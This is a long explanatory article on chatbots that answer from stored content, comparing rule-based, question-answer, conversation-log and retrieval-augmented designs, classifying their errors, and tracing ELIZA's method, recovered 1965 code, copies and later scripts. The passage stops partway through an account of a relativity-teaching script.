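# Chatbots that answer from stored content, from ELIZA to retrieval-augmented language models

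## What it means for a chatbot to answer from stored content

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Some chatbots compose each reply from scratch, but many work from stored content, which is text that someone wrote earlier and that the program selects, fills in or looks up when a message arrives. This text may be a stock phrase, an answer from a help page, a line from an old conversation or a paragraph of company policy. Banks, airlines and hospitals use such programs for routine questions.

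In the early 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which is often considered the first chatbot. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and dates the term "chatbot" to the mid-1990s. Specialists use the term more narrowly than the public does. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, reserve it for programs that make extended small talk, but acknowledge that most people also apply it to the assistant on a company's website.

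A rule-based chatbot takes its replies from hand-written patterns, each paired with a fixed or fill-in reply. A retrieval chatbot searches a store of text for the item that best fits the user's message and bases its reply on that item. The main alternative to both is a large language model that answers only from what its parameters retain from training on huge amounts of text. According to a 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, such a model sometimes makes up plausible answers, has never seen an organisation's private documents, and has no information from after its training. Developers therefore often fetch relevant documents first and have the model write from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

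Programs that answered questions from a computer's store existed before ELIZA, but the early ones stored data and computed their answers. *BASEBALL* (Green, Wolf and colleagues, 1961) describes a program that held the date, place, teams and scores of every American League game for one year. It turned "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" into a list of known and wanted values (team Red Sox, month July, day 7, place unknown) and searched the games for a match. To find on how many days in July eight teams played, it counted the teams that played each day, then counted the days with eight. When nothing matched, it printed NO DATA. LUNAR, built for geologists studying the Apollo 11 moon rocks, translated an English question into a small program and ran it on a table of chemical analyses with 13,000 entries. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978)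 reports that LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly at a demonstration in 1971. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% because of real difficulties with grammar or meaning. LUNAR never had a full trial in daily use. Unlike a chatbot with a store of text, both programs gave answers that nobody had written beforehand. A text store does not need data arranged in tables and can cover any subject that somebody has written about, but a program that only looks up text cannot compute new answers, such as a count of games.

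### From message to reply

Whatever the store holds, the program goes through much the same steps.

1. It cleans up the message. It may strip punctuation, even out capital letters or discard words that carry little meaning. ELIZA, once it had found a keyword, threw away everything after the next comma or full stop.
2. It matches the message against the store, either by looking for particular words in a particular order or by computing how similar the message is to each stored item.
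3. It chooses an item, or a handful of them. Hand-written rules often carry priorities for this purpose, and a similarity search takes the highest scores.
4. It produces the reply, by printing the item unchanged, by filling its blanks with the user's own words, or by passing it to a language model to rewrite.
5. If nothing fits, it uses a fallback, which is whatever the developer has provided for that case. ELIZA's was what Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, called "a content-free remark", or sometimes a reply built from something the user had typed earlier.

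The matching method in step 2 largely determines whether step 5 happens. If a message contains none of the patterns, a rule-based program has nothing to print and has to fall back. A similarity search, however, always has a top-scoring item, even if the score is poor. Jurafsky and Martin's formula for replying from a collection of conversations picks the stored turn most similar to the message, so as written it always returns one. A developer who wants a fallback has to set a minimum score.

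### Four designs and one customer

The textbook divides chatbots into rule-based ones and ones that draw on a large body of text. A finer division, based on what the store contains and who wrote the words the user reads, is more useful for judging reliability.

| Design | What the store contains | Who writes the final words |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with templates | Patterns, each with a reply | The developer, apart from words copied from the user |
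| Question-answer pairs | Questions, each with an answer | The person who wrote the answer |
| Conversation logs | Messages that people once sent each other | Someone who was replying to somebody else |
| Passages for a language model (RAG) | Documents, cut into passages | The language model |

Suppose a customer writes to a shop: "I bought a kettle three weeks ago and lost the receipt. Can I still send it back?" Under the shop's policy, customers who return an item within 30 days can get a refund if they have the receipt, or an exchange or a credit note if they don't.

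In the rule-based version, a developer has written a pattern that matches "send" followed somewhere by "back", with the reply "You can return any item within 30 days if you have your receipt." The customer's message matches, so the customer gets that reply, which is accurate but answers only half the question. If the customer had written "return it" instead, this pattern would have failed, and the reply would have depended on whether the developer had thought of that wording too.

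If the stored content is question-answer pairs, the program compares the customer's message with the stored questions. The closest match is "What if I no longer have my receipt?", so the program prints the answer that someone in customer service wrote for it: "We can exchange the item or give you a credit note." This is more useful, but it leaves out the 30-day limit. That limit is in another pair, under "How long do I have to return something?", and the program prints only one answer.

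A program working from logs looks for an earlier customer who wrote something similar and repeats what the staff member said next. The reply might be "No problem, I can see the order on your account, just bring it in." This is fluent and polite, and it was true for the original customer, who had ordered online, but it may not be true for the owner of the kettle.

The RAG version finds the two relevant paragraphs of the policy and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model writes that three weeks is within the 30-day limit and that, without a receipt, the customer can choose an exchange or a credit note. This is the best of the four replies, and the only one whose wording no person wrote or approved.

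That trade-off matters a good deal in medicine, where a manufacturer has to show regulators that a product is safe. In *Reaching the last mile*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) worked through European law for a chatbot that supports stroke survivors. They note that clinicians can check every possible reply of a rule-based chatbot in advance, but the conversation is stiff and takes a great deal of scripting. A purely rule-based program also falls outside the EU's AI Act, even if it is a medical device, while adding any machine learning brings it under the Act. With RAG, developers can trace a reply back to its source document but must also show that the search finds the right one. Regulators have accepted this design in Prof. Valmed, which retrieves from a controlled database and was the first chatbot certified in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes, for supporting decisions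 on diagnosis and treatment. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative model with a medical device classification. However, their definition of RAG makes the language model optional, so it also includes programs that print an approved answer word for word, which belong with the question-answer pairs above.

Real products often mix designs. Chirpy Cardinal, a social chatbot that a university team built for an Amazon competition, used hand-written templates to talk about films and music, and used language models for other subjects. A ranking component selected which part replied.

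### Sixty years in brief

The designs overlap in time, and none has fully replaced the others. Jurafsky and Martin describe PARRY, COBOT and the 2011 work on translation in more detail.

- 1966: Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA, which builds replies from keyword rules.
- 1971–72: The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues present PARRY, which simulates a person with paranoia. Psychiatrists reading transcripts cannot tell it from real patients.
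- 1995: A.L.I.C.E. appears, a descendant of ELIZA with a far larger rule base.
- 2000: COBOT chats by picking sentences from a collection that includes film scripts and articles on alien abduction.
- 2011: Alan Ritter and colleagues propose treating a reply as a translation of the message, which a program can learn from examples. In the same year IBM's Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!*
- 2019–20: Researchers join retrieval to language models, at first to improve the prediction of words and soon afterwards to answer questions. The name RAG dates from 2020.
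- 2021: Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, presents the program's original code, recovered from MIT's archives after more than fifty years.
- 2026: *Lighthouse* (2026) describes an assistant for exploring civil rights archives in South Carolina that has both a rule-based dialogue manager and one based on a language model.

### Three ways a reply can be wrong

When a chatbot that answers from stored content gives a wrong answer, the stored content may be wrong, the program may have chosen the wrong item, or the reply may misstate the item. The user usually cannot tell which, since the reply reads the same in each case.

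In a store error, the program picks the right item and reports it correctly, but the item is false or out of date. If the shop cut its return period to 14 days in January and nobody changed the stored text, all four designs will still tell the customer that three weeks is fine. The logs are the hardest to repair, because no one goes back to correct old conversations. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) has an example from AskUbuntu, a question site for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The system found a post on configuring a firewall and answered from it correctly, but the instructions were outdated for anyone with a version later than 18.04. Jurafsky and Martin open their chapter on retrieval with an early example of the problem. Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers, recalled that people had twice asked him whether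 his machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures.

In a selection error, the store holds a good answer but the program picks something else. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They asked their test system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. One passage explained that the country faces the ocean where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but it referred to the Philippines only as "the country". The search therefore scored the passage low, and the reply discussed only geography and climate in general. Reusing the shop assistant's old remark about the online order was also a selection error, because the remark was fine in its original conversation.

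In a composition error, the reply states something that the chosen item does not support. For example, a language model might read the kettle policy and promise a full refund. When Leung and colleagues asked for a patient's medical history, the model listed Parkinson's disease with tremors, although the hospital record described someone in general good health until his symptoms began. A less obvious error occurred when the model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. Its passages contained nothing on fundraising, but it replied that the company had raised no funds. A reply is grounded if the retrieved text supports all its claims. Grounded replies can still be false, because a faithful summary of an outdated policy repeats the store error.

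Programs that print stored text whole cannot make composition errors, while programs that fill in templates can make small ones by copying the wrong part of the user's sentence into a blank. The other two kinds of error affect every design.

When the store cannot answer a question at all, the program should use the fallback, or abstention, which means openly declining to answer for lack of a good enough basis. If it replies anyway, the result looks like a selection or composition error, although the cause is a gap in the store. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) lists missing content first and warns that a program is likely to reply anyway when the question is close to the stored material. Such gaps are common. Among the 200 errors that *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analyses, retrieval failure was the largest class, at 32.5%, mainly because the information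 was absent from the collection. The model's failure to use good evidence accounted for another 31.0%.

The mix of errors differs in other systems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) attributes 38.8% of errors to retrieval failure and only 3.3% to misreading the correct source. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) finds that in 19 of 100 errors the right passage never reached the model, while in 24 the model gave only part of the answer. The studies classify errors differently, so their percentages are not exactly comparable, but they show that a chatbot's wrong answer does not necessarily mean the language model made something up, as is commonly assumed.

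These counts include few errors in the stored documents themselves, partly by design. Leung and colleagues exclude such errors from their sixteen types, and the closest category in the news study, confused or outdated timeframes, accounts for 1.8%. When testers take the correct answers from the same documents that the program searches, they count a reply as correct even if it repeats an error in those documents.

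Telling the errors apart matters because different people fix each kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for finding the cause, using the example of an insurance officer whose assistant wrongly says that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (a water heater). If the retrieved passages lack the information needed for the answer, retrieval failed. If they contain it but the reply departs from them, generation failed. If neither check finds a problem, a person reviews the case. On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, the rule gave the right cause 91% of the time. However, it counts bad documents as well as bad searching as "retrieval failure", so someone still has to check whether the document is true.

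## How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

It is fairly easy to find the cause of a bad reply from ELIZA. In his 1966 article, Weizenbaum described the program's method step by step and printed all of DOCTOR, the file of keywords and rules that made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist. A reader can use the article to work out by hand how the program will answer almost any sentence. Weizenbaum did not print the program's code, and nobody could compare it with his description until 2021.

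ELIZA ran on a computer at MIT that many people shared through connected typewriters. A user typed a message and pressed the return key twice, and the program typed its reply on the same typewriter. Users had to leave out question marks because the system treated them as a command to delete the line.

### Keywords and templates

ELIZA's rules were in a separate file called a script. A script lists keywords, each with one or more decomposition rules, which are patterns that split the user's sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule has its own reassembly rules, which are templates that build a reply from stock words and some of those parts. One of DOCTOR's decomposition rules for the keyword "you" is `(0 I 0 YOU)`, where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The first reassembly rule under it is `(WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`, where the 3 stands for the third part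 of the sentence.

If the user types "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA first swaps the pronouns to get "It seems that I hate you". The pattern splits this into "it seems that", "I", "hate" and "you", and the template puts the third part into "Why do you think I hate you". Weizenbaum compared the method to a foreigner who has caught only a couple of words but wants to seem interested. A number other than 0 in a pattern matches exactly that many words, so `(0 I 1 YOU)` would also match here, but would not if "hate" were replaced by "hate and love". A pattern can also match any word from a list, or any word with a certain tag. In DOCTOR, for instance, "mother", "brother" and "wife" all have the tag FAMILY.

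ELIZA has to choose a keyword before it can apply any of these rules. It reads the message from left to right and does four things as it goes.

1. It looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. To save time, it computes a number from 0 to 127 from the word's letters (for "always" the number is 14) and looks only in the slot with that number, a technique called hashing. Weizenbaum's largest dictionary had about 50 keywords and no slot held more than two, so the program could quickly establish that a word was not a keyword, as most words are not.
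2. It makes substitutions. The script can pair a word with a replacement, so that "my" always becomes "your" and "I" becomes "you", whatever the context.
3. It cuts the message down to a single phrase. At a comma or full stop, it discards everything that follows if it has already found a keyword. If it has not, it discards everything up to that point and reads on.
4. It ranks the keywords. The script can give a keyword a number, and a keyword without one counts as 0. A keyword that outranks all earlier ones goes to the top of a list called the keystack, and any other goes to the bottom.

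The cutting limits the ranking. In "I am tired, everybody laughed at me", ELIZA never gets as far as "everybody", however high its rank.

After the scan, ELIZA takes the keyword at the top of the keystack and tries its decomposition rules in order until one matches. Script writers therefore put the most specific rules first and usually end with one that always matches. ELIZA uses the matching rule's reassembly rules in turn, returning to the first after the last. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, ELIZA replies to four sentences about "my mother" or "my father" with "Tell me more about your family", "Who else in your family takes care of you", "Your father" and "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". The script lists the four templates in that order.

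### Three sentences, step by step

Weizenbaum's example is "You are very helpful". The keyword is "you", which the scan changes to "I", so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful". DOCTOR also lists "are" as a keyword, but its rank is no higher, so it goes to the bottom of the keystack. The first pattern for "you" requires "I remind you of" and does not match. The second, `(0 I ARE 0)`, splits the sentence into an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The first template under that pattern is `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4)`, so ELIZA replies "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next sentence to match the same pattern gets a reply that starts "Does it please you to believe I am".

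The sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two keywords, "I" with rank 0 and "everybody" with rank 2. If ELIZA chose keywords by position alone, it would pick "I", which comes first, and reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about "everybody", "nobody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind. The rules for "everybody" produce "Really, everybody" the first time and "Can you think of anyone in particular" the third time.

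The published conversation ends with the user typing only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, so ELIZA has to use a fallback. One fallback is a content-free remark, such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully", which the DOCTOR script lists under the reserved keyword NONE. Another is a reply built from an earlier message and stored in a queue called MEMORY. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, ELIZA replies in the usual way but also applies one of four extra templates, picked at random, and adds the result to this queue. Near the start, the user had typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA discarded "Well", replied "Your boyfriend made you come here" and stored a second version that began "Does that have anything to do with the fact that". Twelve messages later, it printed that second version in answer to "Bullies". ELIZA would have printed the same line for any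 message without a keyword at that point, although it reads like an insight into the user's life.

Weizenbaum wrote only that "a certain counting mechanism" determines when ELIZA may print a stored sentence. In the recovered code, Shrager and his collaborators found a counter that runs from 1 to 4 and then starts again. When a message contains no keyword, ELIZA prints the oldest stored sentence if the counter is at 4. Otherwise it prints one of the NONE remarks.

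### Rules that lead to other rules

Many keywords need the same replies, so a script writer can link one keyword to another instead of repeating them. DOCTOR's entry for "how" consists only of `(=WHAT)`, which makes ELIZA use the rules for "what", with replies such as "Why do you ask". A link can also replace a single reply in a rotation, so "Am I sick" sometimes gets "Do you believe you are sick" and sometimes "Why do you ask". Keywords that link to the same rules also share a rotation. "Men are all alike" and, much later, "You are like my father in some ways" both lead to an invented keyword, DIT, and get its first two replies in turn, "In what way" and "What resemblance do you see".

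The code word PRE makes ELIZA rewrite the sentence before following a link. In the published conversation, the user types "He says I'm depressed much of the time". The scan turns "I'm" into "you're". A PRE rule then rebuilds the end of the sentence as "you are depressed much of the time" and passes it to the rules for "I". One of those rules matches "you are" with "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick" somewhere after it, and produces the reply "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". Without PRE, the writer would have needed a second set of rules for the contraction.

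NEWKEY makes ELIZA drop the current keyword and take the next one from the keystack. "Like" has a rank of 10 because of comparisons such as the one with the father. In "I like my brother" it is a verb, so the pattern for comparisons fails and NEWKEY applies. The next keyword is "I", even though "my" has a higher rank, because only the keyword at the top of the keystack is sure to be in the right place. By the published rules, ELIZA's first reply would be "You say you like your brother" rather than a question about the family.

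These devices let a script cover many wordings with few rules, but a template can still misstate what the user wrote. The pattern behind "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" allows any words between "are" and "depressed". If someone types "I am not sad", the pattern skips "not", and DOCTOR's first reply is "I am sorry to hear you are sad".

### Why a therapist

All of DOCTOR's sentences are in its script, which the program reads as data when it starts. A different script therefore produces a different kind of conversation without any change to the program. By 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. In a later article, which Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that a script can be seen as a program that ELIZA interprets.

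DOCTOR imitates therapists of the school of Carl Rogers, who encourage patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume that the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient and may be wrong. Because patients make it, the script did not need a store of facts about the world. Few other roles offer this advantage. If the customer with the kettle asks about a refund and the shop's chatbot replies "Why do you ask", it has not answered the question.

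Weizenbaum added that DOCTOR did contain some knowledge. The rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking about someone in particular relies on a guess about how people talk, so the script is loosely a model of some part of the world. It was a poor model of therapy, however. Jeff Barnett worked at SDC, a research organisation that ran ELIZA in the 1960s. In a recollection reproduced by Shrager, he says that two psychology professors from UCLA tried the program there, laughed, and called it perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy.

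### The code in the archive

In 2021 Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout of ELIZA's source code, with DOCTOR attached, in Weizenbaum's papers. MIT's libraries have put it online as *Computer conversations, 1965* (Weizenbaum, 1965). The code is in MAD-SLIP, which very few programmers can still read. In *Reading ELIZA*, Marino and Berry (2024) put its length at 411 lines.

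The printout contains an earlier version than the article does. Hay (2024), who compared the scripts, dates the code to March 1965, six months before Weizenbaum submitted the article.

| Feature | 1966 article | Recovered 1965 code |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword ranks | Yes | Yes |
| Keystack and NEWKEY | Yes | No |
| Link from one keyword to another's rules | Yes | Yes |
| Link in place of a single reply | Yes | No |
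| PRE | Yes | No |
| MEMORY queue | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting the message at "but" | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Changing the script during a conversation | Through the system's text editor | Through ELIZA's own commands |

The archive also holds two drafts of DOCTOR. "What" has three replies in the earlier draft and nine in the later one. Hay says the changes suggest that Weizenbaum gradually improved the program's ability to hide its lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan".

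The printout alone could not show whether the code worked, so Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) ran it, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated*. They used software that imitates the original computer, an IBM 7094, and a restored copy of its operating system. Text-recognition software could not read the old printout well enough, so they typed in most of the code by hand. They also wrote replacements for several missing functions. On its first run, the program read the script, accepted "Men are all alike" and crashed because of one missing zero. On 21 December 2024 it answered "In what way". The team estimates that 96% of the running code is exactly as they found it.

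Lane and colleagues then gave the program a corrected copy of the published script and the user's side of the published conversation. The program reproduced ELIZA's side except in two places, where the script relies on features that Weizenbaum had not yet added. "He says I'm depressed much of the time" needs PRE, but the program printed a string of symbols and sometimes crashed a few turns later. When the team typed "I am" instead of "I'm", it gave the published reply. "You are like my father in some ways" needs a link in place of a single reply, but the program printed "= DIT".

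Running the program also exposed a bug that would have been hard to find by reading the code. ELIZA crashes when the user's message contains a number, as in "you are 999 today", because it treats the number as a memory address and tries to read whatever is there. The team left the bug in, since fixing it would have meant changing the core of a historical program.

The tests are good evidence that Weizenbaum described his method accurately, with one omission. He wrote that ELIZA cuts a message at commas and full stops, but the code also cuts at the word "but", and Marino and Berry report that ELIZA could not have produced the published conversation without this rule. For example, ELIZA replies "What makes you think I am not very aggressive" to a sentence that begins "You are not very aggressive but I think". Under the rules in Weizenbaum's article, the reply would have included the rest of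 the sentence.

The tests cannot show that the conversation took place as printed. In an exchange on ELIZAGEN, Shrager's website about the program and its descendants, the Oxford philosopher Peter Millican noted that the line about the boyfriend comes from the last of the four MEMORY templates. He suspected that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to get a more impressive ending. Hay replied that ELIZA picks among the four at random, so the last could easily have come up. Marino and Berry found copies of the conversation with handwritten edits, but they believe Weizenbaum was using them to improve the program, not inventing the dialogue. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly either constructed the conversation or greatly tidied up a real one. In either case, it shows ELIZA at its best rather than how the program usually performed. The only known transcripts of other people using the original ELIZA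 come from a psychiatric experiment in the 1960s, and Shrager's group found them in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel.

### Teaching ELIZA, and its other scripts

Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, because a "teacher" could keep improving its language. He wrote almost nothing more about this teaching, but the recovered code contains a complete mode for it. When a user types a plus sign, ELIZA replies "Please instruct me" and accepts seven commands, including ones to display a keyword's rules, change its rank, and add or replace a reply. Users can also type an asterisk to add a new rule without leaving the conversation. ELIZA can then save the altered script to a file.

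Lane and colleagues print a session in which ELIZA's rules interfere with one another. They taught the program to answer messages beginning with "hi" by replacing that word with "goodbye". This worked for "hi to the cats of the world", but "hi to all my friends" got "Your friends", because "my" outranked the new keyword. After they raised the rank of "hi" to 9, the program answered "Goodbye to all your friends". In the same session, ELIZA answered "your foot itches" with "Why are you concerned over my foot itches". The template makes sense only with a noun such as "foot" after "my", but it copies everything that follows.

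According to *The Mystery of ELIZA's Teachability*, a post on Shrager's site, no later copy of ELIZA is known to have kept this feature. Weizenbaum seems to have replaced it with an ordinary text editor by the time of the 1966 article.

DOCTOR was only one of several scripts. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) list others from the archives: ARITHM taught mathematics, YAPYAP served psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital, SPACKS discussed a poem about the Belsen concentration camp, and another parodied Richard Nixon. They count at least five major versions of the program between 1965 and 1968. Shrager (2024) explains that the tutoring version could make decisions based on logic, whereas the original only reacted to the latest message. The code of the later versions is still missing. The same eight researchers wrote the book *Inventing ELIZA* (July 2026). According to Killscreen's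 *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026), it prints the original code next to scripts that had been missing for decades.

### How copies replaced the original

Most people who have talked to ELIZA have talked to a copy. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote the first influential copy in 1966. He wanted to learn the programming language Lisp, and he worked from the description in Weizenbaum's article. His employer was soon building the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and his program spread over it to universities. The computer that ran Weizenbaum's ELIZA was never connected to that network, as Lane and colleagues point out. AI researchers were adopting Lisp at the time, and the printed DOCTOR script, with its nested brackets, looks just like Lisp code. For about fifty years, most of them believed that Weizenbaum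 had written ELIZA in Lisp.

A second copy reached the general public through the magazine *Creative Computing*, which in 1977 published a short ELIZA that Shrager had written in 1973 in the beginners' language BASIC. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale the same year. Their owners could type in the couple of pages of code, and many adapted it. Shrager estimates that his version led to hundreds of others and may be the most copied program in history.

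ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* compares 27 versions from 1965 to 2025 in eight programming languages. A language model proposed features on which the programs might differ, and people edited the list down to 13 that each program either has or lacks. Software from evolutionary biology then arranged the programs in the family tree that requires the fewest changes. Weizenbaum's original, Cosell's Lisp, Hay's 2021 reconstruction in C++ and several others have the same features and sit together at the root. The versions in BASIC, Python and JavaScript mostly form a separate branch with some simplified Lisp programs. They typically lack keyword ranks, the memory of earlier messages, and backtracking.

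Backtracking lets the program try another way of splitting a sentence when the first one fails. For example, "I said I am tired" becomes "you said you are tired". The first "you" is followed by "said", so the program has to move past it to the second "you" to match `(0 YOU ARE 0)`. A program without backtracking may miss the match. Without ranks, it will choose "everybody" over "I" only if its keywords happen to be in a helpful order, and without memory it can answer "Bullies" only with stock remarks. People who knew ELIZA from a home computer had reason to think it cruder than it was.

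The family tree is less secure than the list of missing features. As a test, ELIZAGEN included a file-handling program unrelated to conversation, and it ended up in the middle of the ELIZA family. The 13 features evidently describe pattern matching in general. The scoring also has oddities, such as a COBOL version that counts as recalling memories in order although it has no memory rules. Programs can end up close together because their authors made similar simplifications, so the tree does not prove who copied whom. The testimony of Cosell and Shrager, who wrote the Lisp and BASIC versions, is better evidence for those two programs.

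### Was ELIZA meant to be a chatbot?

The copies spread DOCTOR but not the rest of the system, which in Shrager's view also hid ELIZA's purpose. He believes Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people interpret a computer's output, rather than a chatbot, and that DOCTOR was only an example.

Shrager starts with the title of the 1966 article, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. He also cites a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum described a simple method for playing the board game gomoku and was mainly interested in the illusion of spontaneity it created. The ELIZA article proposes experiments. In one, people would believe they were exchanging messages with a person in another room, and the researchers would make the script worse in controlled steps to see when they stopped believing it. Shrager's group has since found a signed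 outline for an unfinished companion paper on experiments with misunderstanding in conversation. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA, with the YAPYAP script, to study communication.

The documents make a good case that research was one of Weizenbaum's purposes and that DOCTOR was never the whole project, but they do not support the claim in Shrager's subtitle that Weizenbaum did not intend ELIZA as a chatbot "at all". Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed Weizenbaum in the 1970s for her history of AI, wrote that ELIZA's purpose was to simulate or caricature a Rogerian therapist. Shrager regards this as an account after the fact. However, Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments he proposed, and his 1966 article had other aims as well. He wanted a later version to draw on a store of facts, learn from the people it talked to and reveal what it had not understood.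 He hoped it would become "an interesting and even useful conversational partner", which is a fair description of a chatbot. Shrager calls his own account a hypothesis, and in the paper he wrote with Lane a year later, the team found it unclear whether Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as AI or as something closer to a rebuke to it.

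## How later programs kept track of a conversation

Suppose the customer with the kettle reads that the shop takes back any item within 30 days with a receipt, and writes "And if I don't have one?" A program that looks only at the latest message has almost nothing to match, because the words "return" and "receipt" are in earlier messages. People leave out what the other person already knows, so they commonly type things like "Why?", "maybe" and "the second one", which mean little by themselves.

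ELIZA had very little memory of earlier messages. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum reprinted the program's best-known conversation and wrote that any continuity readers had noticed was "entirely illusionary", except in the last reply. Every other reply was based only on the message just before it. For example, "Who else in your family takes care of you" seems to follow from an earlier remark about the user's mother, but ELIZA produced it from the sentence "My mother takes care of me" alone. The last reply, about the boyfriend, came from the MEMORY queue.

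Weizenbaum and, a few years later, Colby gave their programs more state, meaning information that a program keeps between messages and that changes its later replies. Weizenbaum's programs kept track of the subject and of facts the user had supplied, while Colby's PARRY also kept track of a mood.

### Two meanings of "maybe"

Weizenbaum pictured a conversation as a tree. The script sets the overall context, such as a session with a therapist, and each new subject opens a subcontext branching off from it. Small talk at a party moves from one subject to the next and rarely turns back. Two physicists trying to understand an experiment keep returning to earlier points and, if all goes well, finish with the question they started from. To follow such a conversation, a program has to record the current subject and roughly predict what the user will probably say next.

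He first tried this in DOCTOR by letting a decomposition rule open a subcontext when it matched. For instance, the pattern `(0 MY (/FAMILY) DRINKS 0)` matches "my father drinks", and from then on the program can treat the subject as a relative with a drinking habit. Later rules can check whether a suitable subcontext is open and, if so, switch to patterns and templates written for it.

In Weizenbaum's example, the user gives a reason that begins with "because", and DOCTOR replies "Is that the real reason". The user types "Maybe", which the program treats as a no, replying "What is a better reason then". The user then mentions a stomach ache and a headache, which opens a subcontext about pain, and DOCTOR replies that the headache has a psychological cause. When the user types "Maybe" again, the program treats it as a yes and replies "You think coming here might help alleviate your head pain".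 The original ELIZA would have had to handle both messages with the same rules. Weizenbaum decided in advance how the program would read "maybe" in each subcontext, so a user who meant it the other way would have got the wrong reply.

### Scripts that call other scripts

DOCTOR still could not calculate anything, so Weizenbaum wrote a new program, also called ELIZA, which replaced the old one. It could hold three scripts in memory at once and fetch others from a disk. One script could call another for a particular subject and take over again afterwards, much as a program calls a subroutine.

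Weizenbaum imagined a hospital where the program uses a main script to ask a new patient enough questions to choose a department, then switches to that department's script. "Tone" would mean muscle tone in the script for internal medicine and a sound in the one for ear complaints. A single script for the whole hospital could in principle do the same job, but it would be very long and hard to change. Short scripts were also more practical to write, since a specialist might have time for a few pages on ear complaints.

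### The area of a ball

The new ELIZA also had an evaluator, which worked out formulas and stored the results. Weizenbaum demonstrated it with a conversation in which the user starts by typing that the area of a circle is pi times the radius squared, the area of a sphere is pi times the *diameter* squared, the area of a square is the side squared, and the diameter of an "object" is twice its radius.

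The user then types that the radius of a ball is 10 and asks for its area. The program has three formulas for area but no definition of a ball. It replies that assuming the ball is a circle is consistent, and prints "Shall I go on?" The user types "no". The program then proposes that the ball is a sphere and an object. It needs both assumptions because the formula for a sphere uses the diameter, and only objects have a rule for converting radius to diameter. The user types "yes", and the program answers 1256.6359, which is pi times the square of the diameter, 20.

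The program keeps this information for later questions. When the user asks for the ball's diameter, it answers 20 without asking anything further. When the user gives the radius of a globe and adds that a globe is a sphere and a sphere is an object, the program calculates the area immediately. For a dish with a radius of 10, the program suggests that the dish is a circle, the user agrees, and the program gives an area of 314.15899. It would presumably have given the same area for the ball if the user had accepted its first suggestion. The program can identify which assumptions would let it finish the calculation, but it relies on the user to know which one is true.

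The user can also add vocabulary. The user tells the program that a plate has a side of 10 and that "board" means "plate", and the program then gives three times the side of the board as 30. The user names that number x, defines a function that squares a number and subtracts the number from the result, and gets 870 for x. Then the user teaches the program a few German phrases, including "wieviel ist" for "what is", and asks for x squared in German, but types "is" instead of "ist". The program replies "I didn't understand you". The user corrects the word and gets 900.

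This script has only about a dozen main keywords, including "let", "call" and "compute". It can be this short because the user supplies the facts and the evaluator computes the answers, so nobody has to write a reply for each possible question. However, its range is very narrow. Weizenbaum pointed out that "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of the keywords. DOCTOR might have produced a plausible reply, but the new script would only output a message that it had not understood, because Weizenbaum had designed it to reveal the kind of failure that DOCTOR's replies concealed.

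### A lesson about clocks

Edwin Taylor, of MIT's Education Research Center, wrote a script for the new ELIZA that teaches a point from the theory of relativity. It asks the student how to make a clock in San Francisco and a clock in New York read the same time. The student may ask questions first, then types "ready" to start the quiz.

The student in the printed conversation suggests carrying a watch from one city to the other. The program asks whether the watch will travel much more slowly than light. The student replies "of course", and the program accepts the method, then offers to stop or try another. It returns to its earlier question about what to send between the cities, and this time the student answers "light". The light will travel "from st louis in both directions", and the student agrees to treat St Louis as the midpoint.

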